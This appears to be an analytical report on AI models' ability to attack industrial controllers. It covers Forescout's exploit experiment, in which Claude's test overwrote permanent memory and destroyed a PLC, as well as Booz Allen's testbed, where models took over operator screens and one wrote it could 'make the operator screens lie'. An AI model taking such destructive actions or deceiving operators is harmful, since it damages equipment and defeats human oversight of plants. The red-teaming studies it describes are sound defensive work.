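Forescout reports using about 2,600 input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens. At Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million output tokens, that comes to about $33. Most of the other $500 probably went to having the model reread its long working record at each step, which the published token counts seem to omit. If so, the expense came mainly from keeping a large amount of unfamiliar firmware in the model's context.

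In a new session, the researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the demonstrations into a program that would let an attacker keep control of the controller remotely. Claude tried increasingly complex versions while exploring the controller's memory. One version overwrote part of the permanent memory, and the controller never worked again. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists this as *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), but it happened in a laboratory and harmed no industrial plant.

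Daniel dos Santos, who leads the research team, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed a researcher's help deciding what to exploit and how. Forescout also acknowledges that the same researcher, working without AI, might have done the job faster and more cheaply and kept the controller working. The experiment shows that an agent and an expert together could adapt a known flaw to a closed device in one case, but not how much Claude contributed, because Forescout didn't test the researcher working alone.

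### Forescout's benchmark on ordinary software

In April 2026, Forescout had reported much better results on a benchmark of simpler tasks. It ran eight models as agents with a command line and analysis tools, and wrote their instructions as an inexperienced attacker would. In two tasks, the models had to identify a flaw in a short piece of source code, and in two they had to produce a working exploit of a small program. Each model had up to five attempts per task and could try the second exploit only if it had succeeded at the first.

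All eight models completed both research tasks. Four of them (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5) produced the simpler exploit unaided, and only Claude and Kimi produced the harder one. GPT-5.3-codex refused both exploit tasks.

In the 2025 edition, Forescout found that 48 per cent of models failed the first research task and 55 per cent failed the second. Comparing these rates with zero failures in 2026 exaggerates the progress, because the 2025 edition covered 50 models, including poor ones sold on criminal forums, while the 2026 edition covered eight that Forescout chose largely for their strength. A fairer comparison uses the five model families that appear in both years' results. None of their older versions fully solved the second research task, and all five newer ones did.

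The newer versions did not do clearly better on exploits. Three of the five older versions completed the simpler exploit with a researcher carrying out their instructions, and two of the newer ones completed it alone. Gemini 3 Pro failed the harder exploit that its predecessor had completed with help. Forescout suggests that small errors in commands distracted the model from its plan when no one was there to correct it. The need for a human guide therefore extends beyond controllers.

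Forescout then tested the models on a more realistic target, OpenNDS. This open-source software provides the login page on many public Wi-Fi networks. Each model had five runs to find a serious flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Five of the 40 runs succeeded, three of them by Claude, and 28 ended in false alarms. Kimi failed all five of its runs, so even within IT, its perfect score on the four simple tasks did not carry over to a real product.

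A follow-up showed how useful a restartable target is. An agent-based tool called RAPTOR raised 72 alerts about a newer version of OpenNDS and dismissed 66 of them. Forescout then gave another Claude agent the error logs and a running copy of the software that the agent could restart after a crash. This agent eliminated four of the remaining six alerts, leaving two genuine flaws that nobody had reported. On a controller without logs, those four checks would have been slower, and a crash during any of them might have ended the testing.

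### What the two studies can show together

Both studies come from the same company, used Opus 4.6 at least in part, and gave the agent a command line and analysis tools, but they differed in nearly every other way.

| | Benchmark | Controller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Small programs and OpenNDS | One physical PLC |
| Code available | Source code | Machine code |
| Starting point | A program with a flaw to find or exploit | A known flaw and an exploit for a similar PLC |
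| Human help | None after the instructions in the model tests | Frequent, from an expert |
| Attempts | Up to five per model and task | Several sessions towards one result |
| After a bad test | Start again | Restart, or buy another PLC |

Claude had more help with the controller and started from a working exploit, yet it struggled more than it had on the small programs. This suggests the controller was harder, but it doesn't show why. Missing source code, an unfamiliar operating system, poor feedback and a more complex flaw could each explain the trouble. The studies also don't give comparable success rates, because a rate can't be calculated from a single result that a researcher helped to produce.

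The reported costs are less informative than they look. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built one exploit for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, in half a day for under $1,000, without human help. Forescout's model bill for the controller work was also under $1,000, at $535.74, but it left out the expert's time and the replaceable device that the work needed.

### Whether embedded work will catch up

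One explanation of the difference is that AI work on embedded devices lags behind IT work and will follow it. Forescout largely takes this view. The best argument for it is that Opus 4.6 also struggled with difficult exploits on ordinary computers. Carlini and colleagues say that it almost never managed one by itself in Anthropic's internal tests. On a set of Firefox flaws, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Bajaj and colleagues also used Opus 4.6 on the Linux kernel, where it was stuck on one obstacle for two days until a human expert found a way round it. Much of the help Claude needed with the WAGO controller may therefore reflect the model's general limits, and a newer model might need far less.

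Results with other firmware suggest the same. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found flaws in closed smartphone firmware that gave full control of the phones, but they have not published the details. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes agents that found new flaws in the firmware that computers use to start securely. Those agents had the source code and the projects' own test systems, so a lack of information and feedback may be a greater obstacle than the firmware itself.

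Heelan is almost certain that agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits from the firmware of many routers and cameras within a week. He had not tried it, and many of those devices run Linux, so the prediction may not extend to PLCs. PulseAugur's *LLM framework achieves 90% success in autonomous OT network vulnerability management* reports that a system called APIOT found, exploited and patched flaws in industrial devices that run without a full operating system, all without human intervention. A language model wrote that summary, so the claim should be checked against the original study, but it is reason enough not to say that nobody has done this.

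The opposing explanation is that scarce hardware and irreversible errors will still set industrial systems apart from IT systems, however capable the models become. Bajaj and colleagues needed extra hardware in their firmware work on unnamed small embedded devices. When they let an agent plan its own checks, it asked them to buy a device for recording Bluetooth traffic and needed someone to handle the equipment. The recorded traffic showed that one of the flaws the agent had reported was a false alarm. The agent had already read the firmware and reached the wrong conclusion, although a more careful reading might have settled the matter.

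They conclude that checking firmware on physical devices is slow and limited by the supply of devices. *FlexEmu* (2025) likewise notes that methods tied to hardware are hard to scale. A better model could need fewer tests and might recognise a dangerous test beforehand, but it can't make a controller restart faster or recover from damage to its permanent memory.

The two explanations are compatible, and there is some evidence for each. The skill gap will probably shrink, since much of the work is reading code and writing programs. The hardware will probably keep the cost per target higher and make it harder to run thousands of attempts at once. That protects rare or expensive controllers more than common ones, and it is a weak barrier to an attacker with money. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* rightly notes that $500 means nothing to a state. Such an attacker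 can also buy many controllers, and an exploit that works reliably on one may work on every device with the same model and firmware.

We also can't infer from one destroyed controller how often agents make such errors. The loss was a failure because the researcher wanted lasting control of the controller. An attacker who only wanted to stop the device would have succeeded.

### Attacks that leave the firmware alone

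Neither explanation applies well to the many industrial attacks that require no firmware exploit. Weeks before Forescout published its experiment, suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water utilities in 12 US states. According to ITPro, attacks on the country's water systems in recent months targeted PLCs exposed to the internet, and the attackers changed network addresses and passwords. Cybersecurity Dive reports that some operators temporarily could not monitor their systems and had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods.

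The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 didn't need a firmware exploit either, and Forescout says attackers still have easier ways to cause many kinds of harm than the method it tested. An agent that can't exploit a controller's firmware may still be dangerous to a plant whose controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them.

Firmware exploits matter most for ambitious attacks. In earlier research, Forescout adapted the same flaw for a scenario in which an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge. Ordinary commands may not give an attacker that much control. The work took considerable expertise, and the team then advised most owners not to make such attacks a top priority. It now thinks owners should reconsider because of AI.

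## Real-time control and knowledge of the physical process

An attacker who can send a controller any command still has to know which command will have the intended effect and when to send it. Language-model agents are far too slow to steer fast equipment themselves, but this is only a partial limit because many processes are slow and a controller keeps acting on a changed setting without further instructions. A lack of knowledge about the plant is probably a bigger obstacle than speed.

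### The scan cycle and an agent's reaction time

A PLC repeats a short routine called the scan cycle. In each cycle, it reads its sensors, runs its program on those readings, and updates its outputs, such as the signal that switches on a pump. On fast equipment, one cycle might take 10 milliseconds.

The timing also has to be deterministic, which means that every cycle, not just the average one, finishes within a known limit. Suppose a controller reads a motor's speed every 10 milliseconds and finds that it has risen by one revolution per minute. The controller calculates that the speed is rising by 100 revolutions per minute every second. If the interval was actually 20 milliseconds, the true figure is 50, and the controller will brake too hard. Many PLCs have a watchdog, a timer that halts the program if a cycle takes too long.

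An AI agent doesn't guarantee a response within a fixed time. One step might take 3 seconds and the next 40. If a step takes 5 seconds, the agent misses 500 cycles of a 10-millisecond controller before it responds to a single reading, and an agent a hundred times faster would still miss five.

The harm from a delay depends on how quickly disturbances in the process grow. During a 5-second delay, a disturbance that doubles every half second doubles ten times, growing about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every ten minutes grows by 0.6 per cent. An agent with that delay therefore can't keep a fast, unstable machine in balance by issuing each correction itself, but it could control a slow process that way.

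### Why a slow agent can still do harm

People are also too slow to run a 10-millisecond loop themselves. Someone who reacts in a quarter of a second misses 25 cycles, and reading a screen takes much longer. Operators therefore choose the set point and leave the rapid adjustments to the controller. The intruders who opened circuit breakers in Ukraine in 2015 relied on the same division of work, and an AI agent could too.

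Many processes also leave an agent plenty of time to act. Suppose the pump raises the level in the town's water tank by 10 per cent of the tank's capacity every hour. The tank then takes three hours to fill from 70 per cent. An agent that needs 5 seconds per step could take 2,160 steps in that time, checking the level and correcting its mistakes along the way.

Attacks on supermarket refrigeration in the autumn of 2026 show that changing a setting can disrupt a physical process without further action by the attacker. The first wave hit France in October, and a second hit several other countries on the night of 1 November. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that somebody set the refrigerators and freezers of a Stockholm shop to 50°C at about 2 a.m., and that the staff noticed only hours later. The attackers did not need to stay connected, because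 the shop's own controllers ran the heating. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports no evidence that AI was involved, but an AI agent would not have needed to react quickly to carry out the attack.

An attacker who can change a controller's program can manipulate even fast equipment by writing the rapid responses in advance for the controller to run in every cycle. Stuxnet worked this way. An AI agent could spend hours on the same kind of programming because it would not have to respond in real time itself.

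The agent could not correct its mistakes once the attack began. If a machine reacted unexpectedly within a second, the reaction would be over before the agent had read the first result. The attacker would have to predict the machine's behaviour or rehearse on an accurate copy, so the agent's slow reaction time makes knowledge of the physical process more important.

Slow processes also give defenders time. The operator of the water tank has the same three hours to notice the rising level. An intruder in Athens set a butcher's refrigeration unit to 150°C, according to The Korea Times. A technician took two hours to regain control, and the meat did not spoil.

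### Three outcomes of rising difficulty

The easiest outcomes for an attacker to cause are **loss of view and a stopped process**, which require little or no knowledge of the process. In March 2026, ransomware reached the SCADA system of the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. Staff worked manually for about 16 hours, and the city said the plant kept running and remained safe throughout, according to *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial research team of the Russian security company Kaspersky.

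Attackers who want to do more than this often fail. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck 30 wind and solar sites and a large heat and power plant in Poland. The wind and solar sites lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national incident response team, concluded that the attackers had wanted to cut off heat to the large plant's customers but failed. They did stop a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant, which CERT Polska says supplies heat to 50,000 people. Although the attackers reached industrial devices at many sites, this stoppage was the main documented physical effect.

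An **uncontrolled disturbance** is harder to achieve. The attacker moves the process away from its normal state but can't predict how far it will go or what will stop it. Starting one takes little process knowledge if the attacker can reach the settings. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes intruders who altered equipment settings at water facilities in five Polish towns during 2025, which put the water supply at risk. Such changes can do serious damage whether or not anyone planned it. A cyber incident in Køge, Denmark, ended with a ruptured main pipe.

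The hardest outcome to achieve is a **chosen physical result**, in which the process does what the attacker intended. The attacker has to predict how the plant, and perhaps its staff, will respond.

Stuxnet is the best-known example of an attack that relied on knowledge of the physical process. It was built for one arrangement of centrifuges and changed their speeds while showing operators normal readings. Its makers needed to know how the machines would respond to stress, how the plant had connected them, and what its staff expected to see. A skilled intruder with full access to the controllers but without that knowledge could probably have stopped the centrifuges, but would have struggled to damage them over a long period without being noticed.

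Process knowledge can help attackers without access to any controller. In 2026, researchers described fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) says that fast16 almost reached Stuxnet's level of specialist knowledge. Its makers understood nuclear weapons physics well enough to distort only certain calculations, so that engineers would get wrong answers without obvious signs of tampering. The intrusion took place entirely on Windows computers, but very few people could have designed the sabotage.

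Some results are less demanding. The supermarket attackers presumably wanted to spoil food, and it is common knowledge that meat spoils in a warm freezer. Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident* reports that the Paris prosecutor counted around 700 victims in the October attack, far too many for the attackers to have studied each shop. The difficulty depends on which result the attacker chooses and how standard the equipment is.

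| Outcome | Process knowledge needed | What an independent safety system does |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of view or a stopped process | Little or none | Nothing about a blank screen, and it may stop the process itself |
| Uncontrolled disturbance | Little to start it, much to predict it | Usually ends it, often by stopping the process |
| Chosen physical result | From common sense to years of study | Forces the attacker to stay within its limits or defeat it |

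Capturing a flag tests none of the three. It shows that an agent found and read a piece of text, and reading text does not change the equipment, even if the text is stored on a controller. The agent might well be able to blank an operator's screen too, since that is largely IT work, but capturing the flag does not show this. Nothing in the exercise moves, heats up or fills while the agent is thinking. An exercise could test some process knowledge if a simulated tank released a flag when it overflowed, but only as much as the simulation contained.

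### How safety systems change the odds

Engineers rate an independent safety system, one with its own sensors, by the chance that it will fail when needed. For one common grade, that chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the system would fail to stop about one of every 100 attacks that pushed a process past the safety threshold.

These ratings describe random faults, and an attacker may try to disable the system first. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker disables it, and *p* the chance that it fails by itself:

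P(safety system does not act) = q + (1 − q) × p

With *q* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.01, the result is 0.307. Making the safety system ten times more reliable would lower this only to about 0.301. If the attacker cannot reach the safety system, *q* is close to zero and the result is close to 0.01. Separating the safety system from the network therefore matters much more here than making it more reliable. The water tank's float switch has no network address, so a remote intruder cannot switch it off.

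In the Triton intrusion of 2017, intruders reached the safety system's controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed their own software on them. Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, an analysis of later malware, describes Triton, which it calls TRISIS, as the first malware aimed at safety systems. The safety controllers detected a fault and automatically shut down the plant. Mandiant, which investigated, thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage.

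The Triton attackers had rare knowledge of the internal workings of one maker's safety controllers, but they evidently did not know, or did not allow for, how the controllers would react to their changes. They wanted control of the safety system but instead stopped the plant, which is the easiest of the three outcomes to cause and led to their discovery. Claude similarly ruined the WAGO controller while trying to gain lasting control of it.

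The trip is weaker evidence of whether the intruders understood the chemical process, because they never got to use that knowledge. A commentator in Security Magazine, discussing an attack on a Saudi plant that was probably this one, said the aim was an explosion. Disabling the safety system would not have caused one by itself. The intruders would also have had to drive the process into a dangerous state, which is a separate and probably harder problem.

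Safety systems make severe damage less likely and shutdowns more likely. This may help an attacker who only wants to stop production, since the attacker just has to cause a disturbance large enough to trigger a shutdown.

Limits inside an ordinary controller offer weaker protection. ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* states a good principle in its title, but if the limit is just another setting, an intruder who can change the temperature may also be able to change the limit. According to Eastern Eye, the attackers in France also disabled alarms in some cases. Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) reports that the head of a Belgian refrigeration company said the affected units needed physical modification. He may have meant adding a physical limit, which would be much harder to remove remotely.

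### A destroyed refrigeration system and malware that deleted itself

In its August 2026 review, Kaspersky ICS CERT contrasted two attacks on Israeli targets. One destroyed industrial equipment. The other involved ZionSiphon, malware that was aimed at water treatment and desalination plants but never ran the code meant to do harm.

In May, refrigeration engineers answered a call about rising temperatures at a food producer's site and found that somebody had reprogrammed the controllers. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that the site had an older refrigeration system and a newer one. The intruder changed only settings and limits on the older system, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder also erased the controller's configuration and drove the system into a state that destroyed three compressors. Profero, the security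 company that handled the response, blamed a group that it links to the Iranian state.

No malware ran on the controllers. The intruder used ordinary functions and understood how the refrigerant should flow, what would destroy the machinery, and which settings protected it. Relief valves opened as the pressure rose, but they are meant to prevent a burst and did not protect the compressors. A protective device guards against the danger it was designed for, and an attacker who knows what that is can look for a danger it doesn't cover.

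The malware ZionSiphon checks which country it is in before it acts. A programming error makes the check fail even in Israel, and the malware then deletes itself. Darktrace, a security company that published an analysis in April, thought a working version could do significant damage. Dragos disagreed, acknowledging that a small correction would let the program run but finding that the code that runs after the check depended on invented details. The program and folder names ZionSiphon uses to recognise a desalination plant are fictional, as are the configuration files it is supposed to alter. Dragos thinks a language model probably guessed the program and folder names.

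Dragos's argument is stronger because it identifies specific things that would have to exist in a plant but don't. ZionSiphon's makers knew the terms used in water treatment but had no facts about any plant. Dragos's view that a language model wrote the code is less certain, since it is based on the character of the code.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* goes too far in concluding that domain knowledge explains the whole difference between the two attacks. ZionSiphon failed because of a programming error, before any knowledge of water treatment could matter. The article also treats the malware's USB-spreading component as working, which would suggest competent programmers who lacked engineering knowledge. But Dragos found errors in that component too, so the makers may simply have been poor programmers.

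ZionSiphon's developers may not have meant it to work. Darktrace, quoted in Security Affairs' *Inside ZionSiphon*, acknowledged that someone might have disabled this version on purpose. The subtitle of DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) raises the possibility of a psychological operation.

The two attackers also had different access. The intruder at the food producer could read the real controllers before changing them, while ZionSiphon's makers seem to have written it for plants they had never seen from the inside. An agent working in a plant's network would soon discover that a file did not exist and could look for the right one. ZionSiphon is therefore good evidence of what happens when somebody writes an industrial attack without access to the plant, perhaps with an older model's help, but weak evidence of what an agent with live access could do.

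### Claude and the simulated water treatment plant

In a defensive experiment, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, gave Claude access to a simulated plant. After an attack, a security team often has only a written account of it, and must rebuild the attack to check whether new defences would stop it. PNNL built an agent called ALOHA to do the rebuilding.

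PNNL's news release *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (January 2026) reports a test on a simulated water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps, and with ALOHA the work took three hours instead of the weeks PNNL would normally expect. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* adds that the test was run in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models.

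The agent had a good deal of help:

- A person supplied a description of the attack in plain English, along with guidance.
- PNNL's scaffold contained ready-made tools for common actions on a network.
- ALOHA worked together with Caldera, existing open-source software for imitating attackers.

The comparison with human experts is an estimate, because no one timed an expert rebuilding the same attack. "Weeks" is also vague. If it meant three 40-hour working weeks, ALOHA was 40 times faster. The time saved may well be large, since rebuilding an attack involves a lot of tedious work entering details and correcting errors. But PNNL developed the tool and Anthropic the model, so both had reason to present the result favourably.

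Three hours for 100 steps averages 108 seconds per step, including retries and any time people spent on guidance. A controller with a 10-millisecond cycle completes more than 10,000 cycles in that time. For a long attack, this pace is more realistic than 5 seconds per step.

The published details concern IT skills. In the one episode Anthropic describes, a ready-made tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, and Claude used another known technique. Loc Truong, who led the project, says in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the attack in that simulation gave an ordinary user privileged access. In a demonstration for IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026), he asked the agent to find a computer's network address, and it succeeded with the second method it tried.

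None of these accounts reports a change in the simulated water. The plant simulation includes a physical process, so some of the 100 steps may have acted on it, but the agent was re-creating an attack that a person had devised. If the description it was given specified which setting to change, the human attacker had supplied the process knowledge and the agent only had to follow the plan. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can quickly carry out a long, known attack in a plant's network, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the model could have worked out what to do to the water.

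### Whether textbook knowledge is enough

Language models are trained on a great deal of engineering text and can explain pumps, compressors and water chemistry to somebody who has never seen a plant. Kaspersky ICS CERT expects that AI will soon make up for the difference between today's clumsy attackers and the specialists behind attacks like Stuxnet. Part of its reasoning is that industrial companies use public models for OT work, which adds knowledge of the field to those models. That happens only if developers train on the conversations, which contracts with business customers often forbid.

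Process knowledge comes in kinds that a model could acquire to very different degrees.

| Knowledge | In the tank example | Where an agent could find it |
|---|---|---|
| General engineering | A tank fills when more water enters than leaves | Training data |
| The type of equipment | Tanks like this often have a float switch | Training data and manuals |
| The particular plant | This tank's switch works, and cuts the power at a certain level | Drawings, maintenance records, staff or a visit |

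A model with good textbook knowledge should suspect that the tank has a float switch, though the agent in the original example did not. But it could not know whether someone had bypassed the switch during a repair eight years ago. General knowledge was enough to attack supermarket refrigeration, because the equipment was standard and the attackers apparently did not mind if the attack failed at some shops. A model could have supplied that knowledge, but hardly any attackers would have needed its help.

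The Israeli case suggests that the facts about a particular plant are sometimes easier to get than one might expect. After the intruder erased the newer controller's configuration, the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel and compare it with the diagram. The controller had held much of what was known about how the system fitted together, and an intruder could have read it before erasing it. An agent that can read such configurations quickly, as models did with substation files in CritBench, might gain much of the plant-specific knowledge that once took an attacker months to collect.

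Readings stored in the historian would help too, but they mostly describe normal operation. If the tank has never come close to overflowing, years of data will contain no trace of the float switch. An agent could fill the gap by changing a setting slightly and watching what happens, but that is slow. If each change takes an hour to show its full effect, ten experiments take ten hours, while ten commands on an office server might take under a minute. Each experiment also gives the operators another chance to notice, and the most informative ones, near the limits of the equipment, are the most likely to trip the plant.

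Models' engineering knowledge probably helps most when an attacker knows IT but not industrial equipment. It helps less when the effect has to be precise, hidden or repeatable at an unusual plant. Dragos estimates that making ZionSiphon work would take months of research into the specific victim, and probably an intrusion to collect the information. That estimate was for human attackers, and no public experiment seems to have measured how much of that time an AI agent could save.

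## Tests of whole attacks against industrial equipment

Two companies published tests in October 2026 that come closer to a complete industrial attack than exercises on files, protocols or single devices. The consultancy Booz Allen ran AI models against real controllers in a laboratory. Its tests suggest that agents can carry out most parts of an industrial attack on real equipment at least once, with people approving the risky steps. The security company Frenos had ten models plan attacks on simulated plants. It reports success rates for these plans, but the models did not have to carry them out.

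### Booz Allen's factory testbed

Booz Allen released its results on 6 October and called them preliminary. The tests took place in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitated a factory. Help Net Security reports that the laboratory contained hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, adds that the equipment came from several manufacturers and that the network had corporate, intermediate and production zones. AISI's Cooling Tower range, by comparison, only simulates its control system.

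Help Net Security reports that the operators gave the models only the boundaries of the network. According to Infocom, the models also received general directions but no "advanced" guidance on IT or OT, so they may have received some basic guidance. Both say the models had no source code or engineering documents. Infocom, citing The Register, reports that Booz Allen used two models from leading providers and declined to name them.

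Booz Allen reports that the models met all eight of its objectives. Broadly, the models had to map the network, match equipment to known weaknesses, write working exploits, move into the systems that run production, and take control of equipment there. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to move from the edge of the network into the control zone and carry out an action there.

The models could also recover from mistakes. In a test on the SCADA platform, a model edited the wrong version of the operator interface and noticed that the displays had not changed. It then found the version the control room was using and took over the operators' screens. In CritBench, older models without industrial tools often lost track of a device's condition after a similar action, so this recovery is decent evidence that newer models do better.

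The same model found that one SCADA gateway was already logged in to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to all of them without another password. The model also wrote that it could "make the operator screens lie". It only inferred this ability, as Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Factory Is Still Running* rightly points out, and did not deceive an operator with false measurements.

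The models mostly used the equipment's own protocols and default passwords. They rarely needed the kind of firmware exploit that Claude struggled with on the WAGO controller, so the two results are compatible.

### What the models did to the equipment

The two news reports describe the scenarios but do not list the eight objectives, so the table sorts the actions the reports describe. These may not match the objectives exactly.

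| Reported action | Result |
|---|---|
| Mapped the network and matched devices to known weaknesses | Information |
| Moved from the edge of the network into the control zone | Access |
| Took over the operators' screens | Loss of view |
| Told a controller to stop, which it at first refused to do | Probably a stopped process |
| Tried to start a motor remotely | Movement, blocked in at least one run |
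| Found a way to pose as a protective relay's missing partner | A plan, with no reported execution |
| Moved the robotic arm | A chosen movement |

Most of these actions gave the models information or access, or blanked a screen. The robotic arm test came closest to achieving a chosen physical result, the hardest of the three physical outcomes. The model gained administrator rights, then mapped the arm's protected zones and limits of motion before making a controlled movement. The agent in the water tank example, by contrast, never looked for the float switch.

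But a robotic arm is designed to go where its controller sends it. Producing a chosen physical result is hard because the attacker must predict how the rest of the process will respond, and there is little to predict when an arm moves through empty space in a laboratory. The equivalent in the town's water system would be switching on the pump, which is much easier than making the tank overflow. A harder test might require a model to spoil a batch of products without the operators noticing. The published accounts describe nothing similar, though a laboratory has good reasons not to damage its own equipment.

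A model found a possible way to attack the protective relay but did not try it. The relay kept sending a request that no device answered. The model detected this, marked the relay as critical to safety, and worked out how an attacker might impersonate the missing device. According to Help Net Security, this could have let the model listen in and, under the right conditions, take control. Because the model did not attempt the attack, the test did not show whether those conditions held.

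The robotic arm test was also separate from the 16-minute run. No account describes a single run that began outside the network and ended with the arm moving. Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, an agent can meet every objective in a series of separate tests and still be unreliable at the whole attack.

### Missing attempts and comparisons

Neither news report gives the number of attempts, which makes "all eight" hard to interpret. With one attempt at each objective, a model with a 50 per cent chance of success per attempt would meet all eight just 0.4 per cent of the time, so a perfect score would suggest a much better model. With 20 attempts at each objective, a model with only a 20 per cent chance per attempt would meet all eight about 91 per cent of the time.

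There was evidently more than one run, and some actions failed. Help Net Security says the models "often" switched methods or found another route after an obstacle, which implies that sometimes they did not. It is unclear whether each of the two models met all eight objectives or whether eight is their combined total.

An ordinary IT test is an example of fuller reporting. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four models 100 times against an identical set of vulnerable services. If a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate is about 40 to 60 per cent. A hundred runs of 16 minutes each would take about 27 hours, plus the time to reset the equipment. That seems feasible for at least one objective if a firm has its own testbed.

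The 16 minutes also come from a single run, which may have been the fastest. Help Net Security counts from when the model breached the perimeter, while Eurasia Review describes a perimeter that was already compromised. Neither says whether the total includes the time people spent considering the model's requests for approval. Speed would matter to a defender who has to react during the attack, but it matters less to an attacker who can wait for months, as the intruders in Ukraine apparently did in 2015.

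Nobody seems to have timed a human team on this testbed either. Help Net Security says that one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. That may well be true of unfamiliar equipment from several manufacturers, but a good engineer who began by trying default passwords might also have been quick. The time saved is therefore an estimate, as it was for Claude's work at Monterrey and on PNNL's simulated plant.

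### Human approval and the defences

Infocom reports that the models needed human approval before every exploit and every action with a physical effect. If the reviewers turned down bad ideas rather than approving every request, they improved the results beyond what the models would have achieved alone. The published accounts don't say how many requests the reviewers refused.

A careful approver could matter a great deal when equipment is fragile. In the earlier invented example, the agent had a one in three chance of succeeding before it destroyed an irreplaceable controller. If an approver stopped half the destructive tests and none of the successful ones, that chance would rise to one in two. An attacker could also use an approver, but would need someone who can recognise a dangerous request. Without an approver, the attack might be faster and more likely to cause an accidental shutdown.

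Firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual machines delayed or blocked some actions and flagged others as unusual. A model could not start the motor because a setting reserved that function for local control. This defence is inexpensive and does not depend on detecting the intruder. However, the models were harder to notice when they used the equipment's own protocols and connections it already trusted. Booz Allen therefore recommends watching for changes to controllers and industrial functions, as well as separating networks more strictly and removing default passwords.

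Neither report mentions security staff responding to the alerts. If nobody acted on them, the tests measured whether the software could detect an intruder, but not whether the plant could stop one. If staff had responded, a model that needed several attempts might have lost its access after the first.

Booz Allen chose the objectives, built the testbed and judged the results. It also sells protection for industrial systems, as its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* describes. The firm reported obstacles as well as successes, but its design choices strongly affected how hard the test was. A factory with unique passwords and no permanently logged-in gateway would probably have been harder to attack. No independent group seems to have repeated the tests.

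Even with these reservations, the results weaken the view that real industrial equipment is too unfamiliar for AI agents. The models found the equipment, read enough about it to operate it, and corrected some of their own errors.

### Booz Allen's ranking of models on IT networks

About a month earlier, Booz Allen had published *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a much more detailed test of IT skill. In it, 18 named American and Chinese models attacked a defended company network. The goal was to become an administrator of Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a company's accounts and permissions. Booz Allen scored the models on evidence such as network traffic and security logs, not on their own claims.

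The Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through an intrusion, with and without a stolen login. The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether the model can find flaws in software without the source code. The table gives six of the 18 results.

| Model | Vulnerability research | Intrusion | Index | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
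| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Movement between machines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | Obtaining logins |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |

Four models reached full control, but Booz Allen considers only Mythos able to complete the whole intrusion. Mythos succeeded in every attempt that began with a stolen login and was the only model to succeed without one.

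The combined index would be a poor predictor of OT skill even if IT results carried over well. Muse Spark and Kimi K3 have the same index, but Muse Spark is much better at intrusion and Kimi K3 is much better at finding flaws. The intrusion score is probably more relevant to the factory tests, where the models mostly used default passwords and ordinary functions. The flaw-finding score might matter more for an attack on a controller's firmware.

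Results did not always carry over within IT either. Booz Allen reports that models of all kinds did very well on a flaw it had planted in a small program, but that nine leading models scored zero on a real flaw in a large software library. In the same passage, it says Anthropic's best models identified the real flaw. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* notes that the report does not reconcile these statements. Eight of the 18 models also have a vulnerability score of zero, which seems to conflict with the claim that models of all kinds did very well on the planted flaw.

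The ranking also depends on the models working without an attack scaffold, which Booz Allen calls a harness. The firm gave each model a computer and let it issue commands one at a time. With a harness, Claude Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos. This improvement resembles the effect of industrial tools in CritBench, and it is very large if the model was the Sonnet 5 that came 15th in the ranking.

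The index and the factory tests cannot be compared model by model, because the index has no OT scores and the two models in the factory tests are unnamed. Those two models may not be among the 18 in the index, and they may have had a scaffold, which was deliberately left out of the index tests. Even if they were named, they could not be ranked against each other, because both met all eight objectives.

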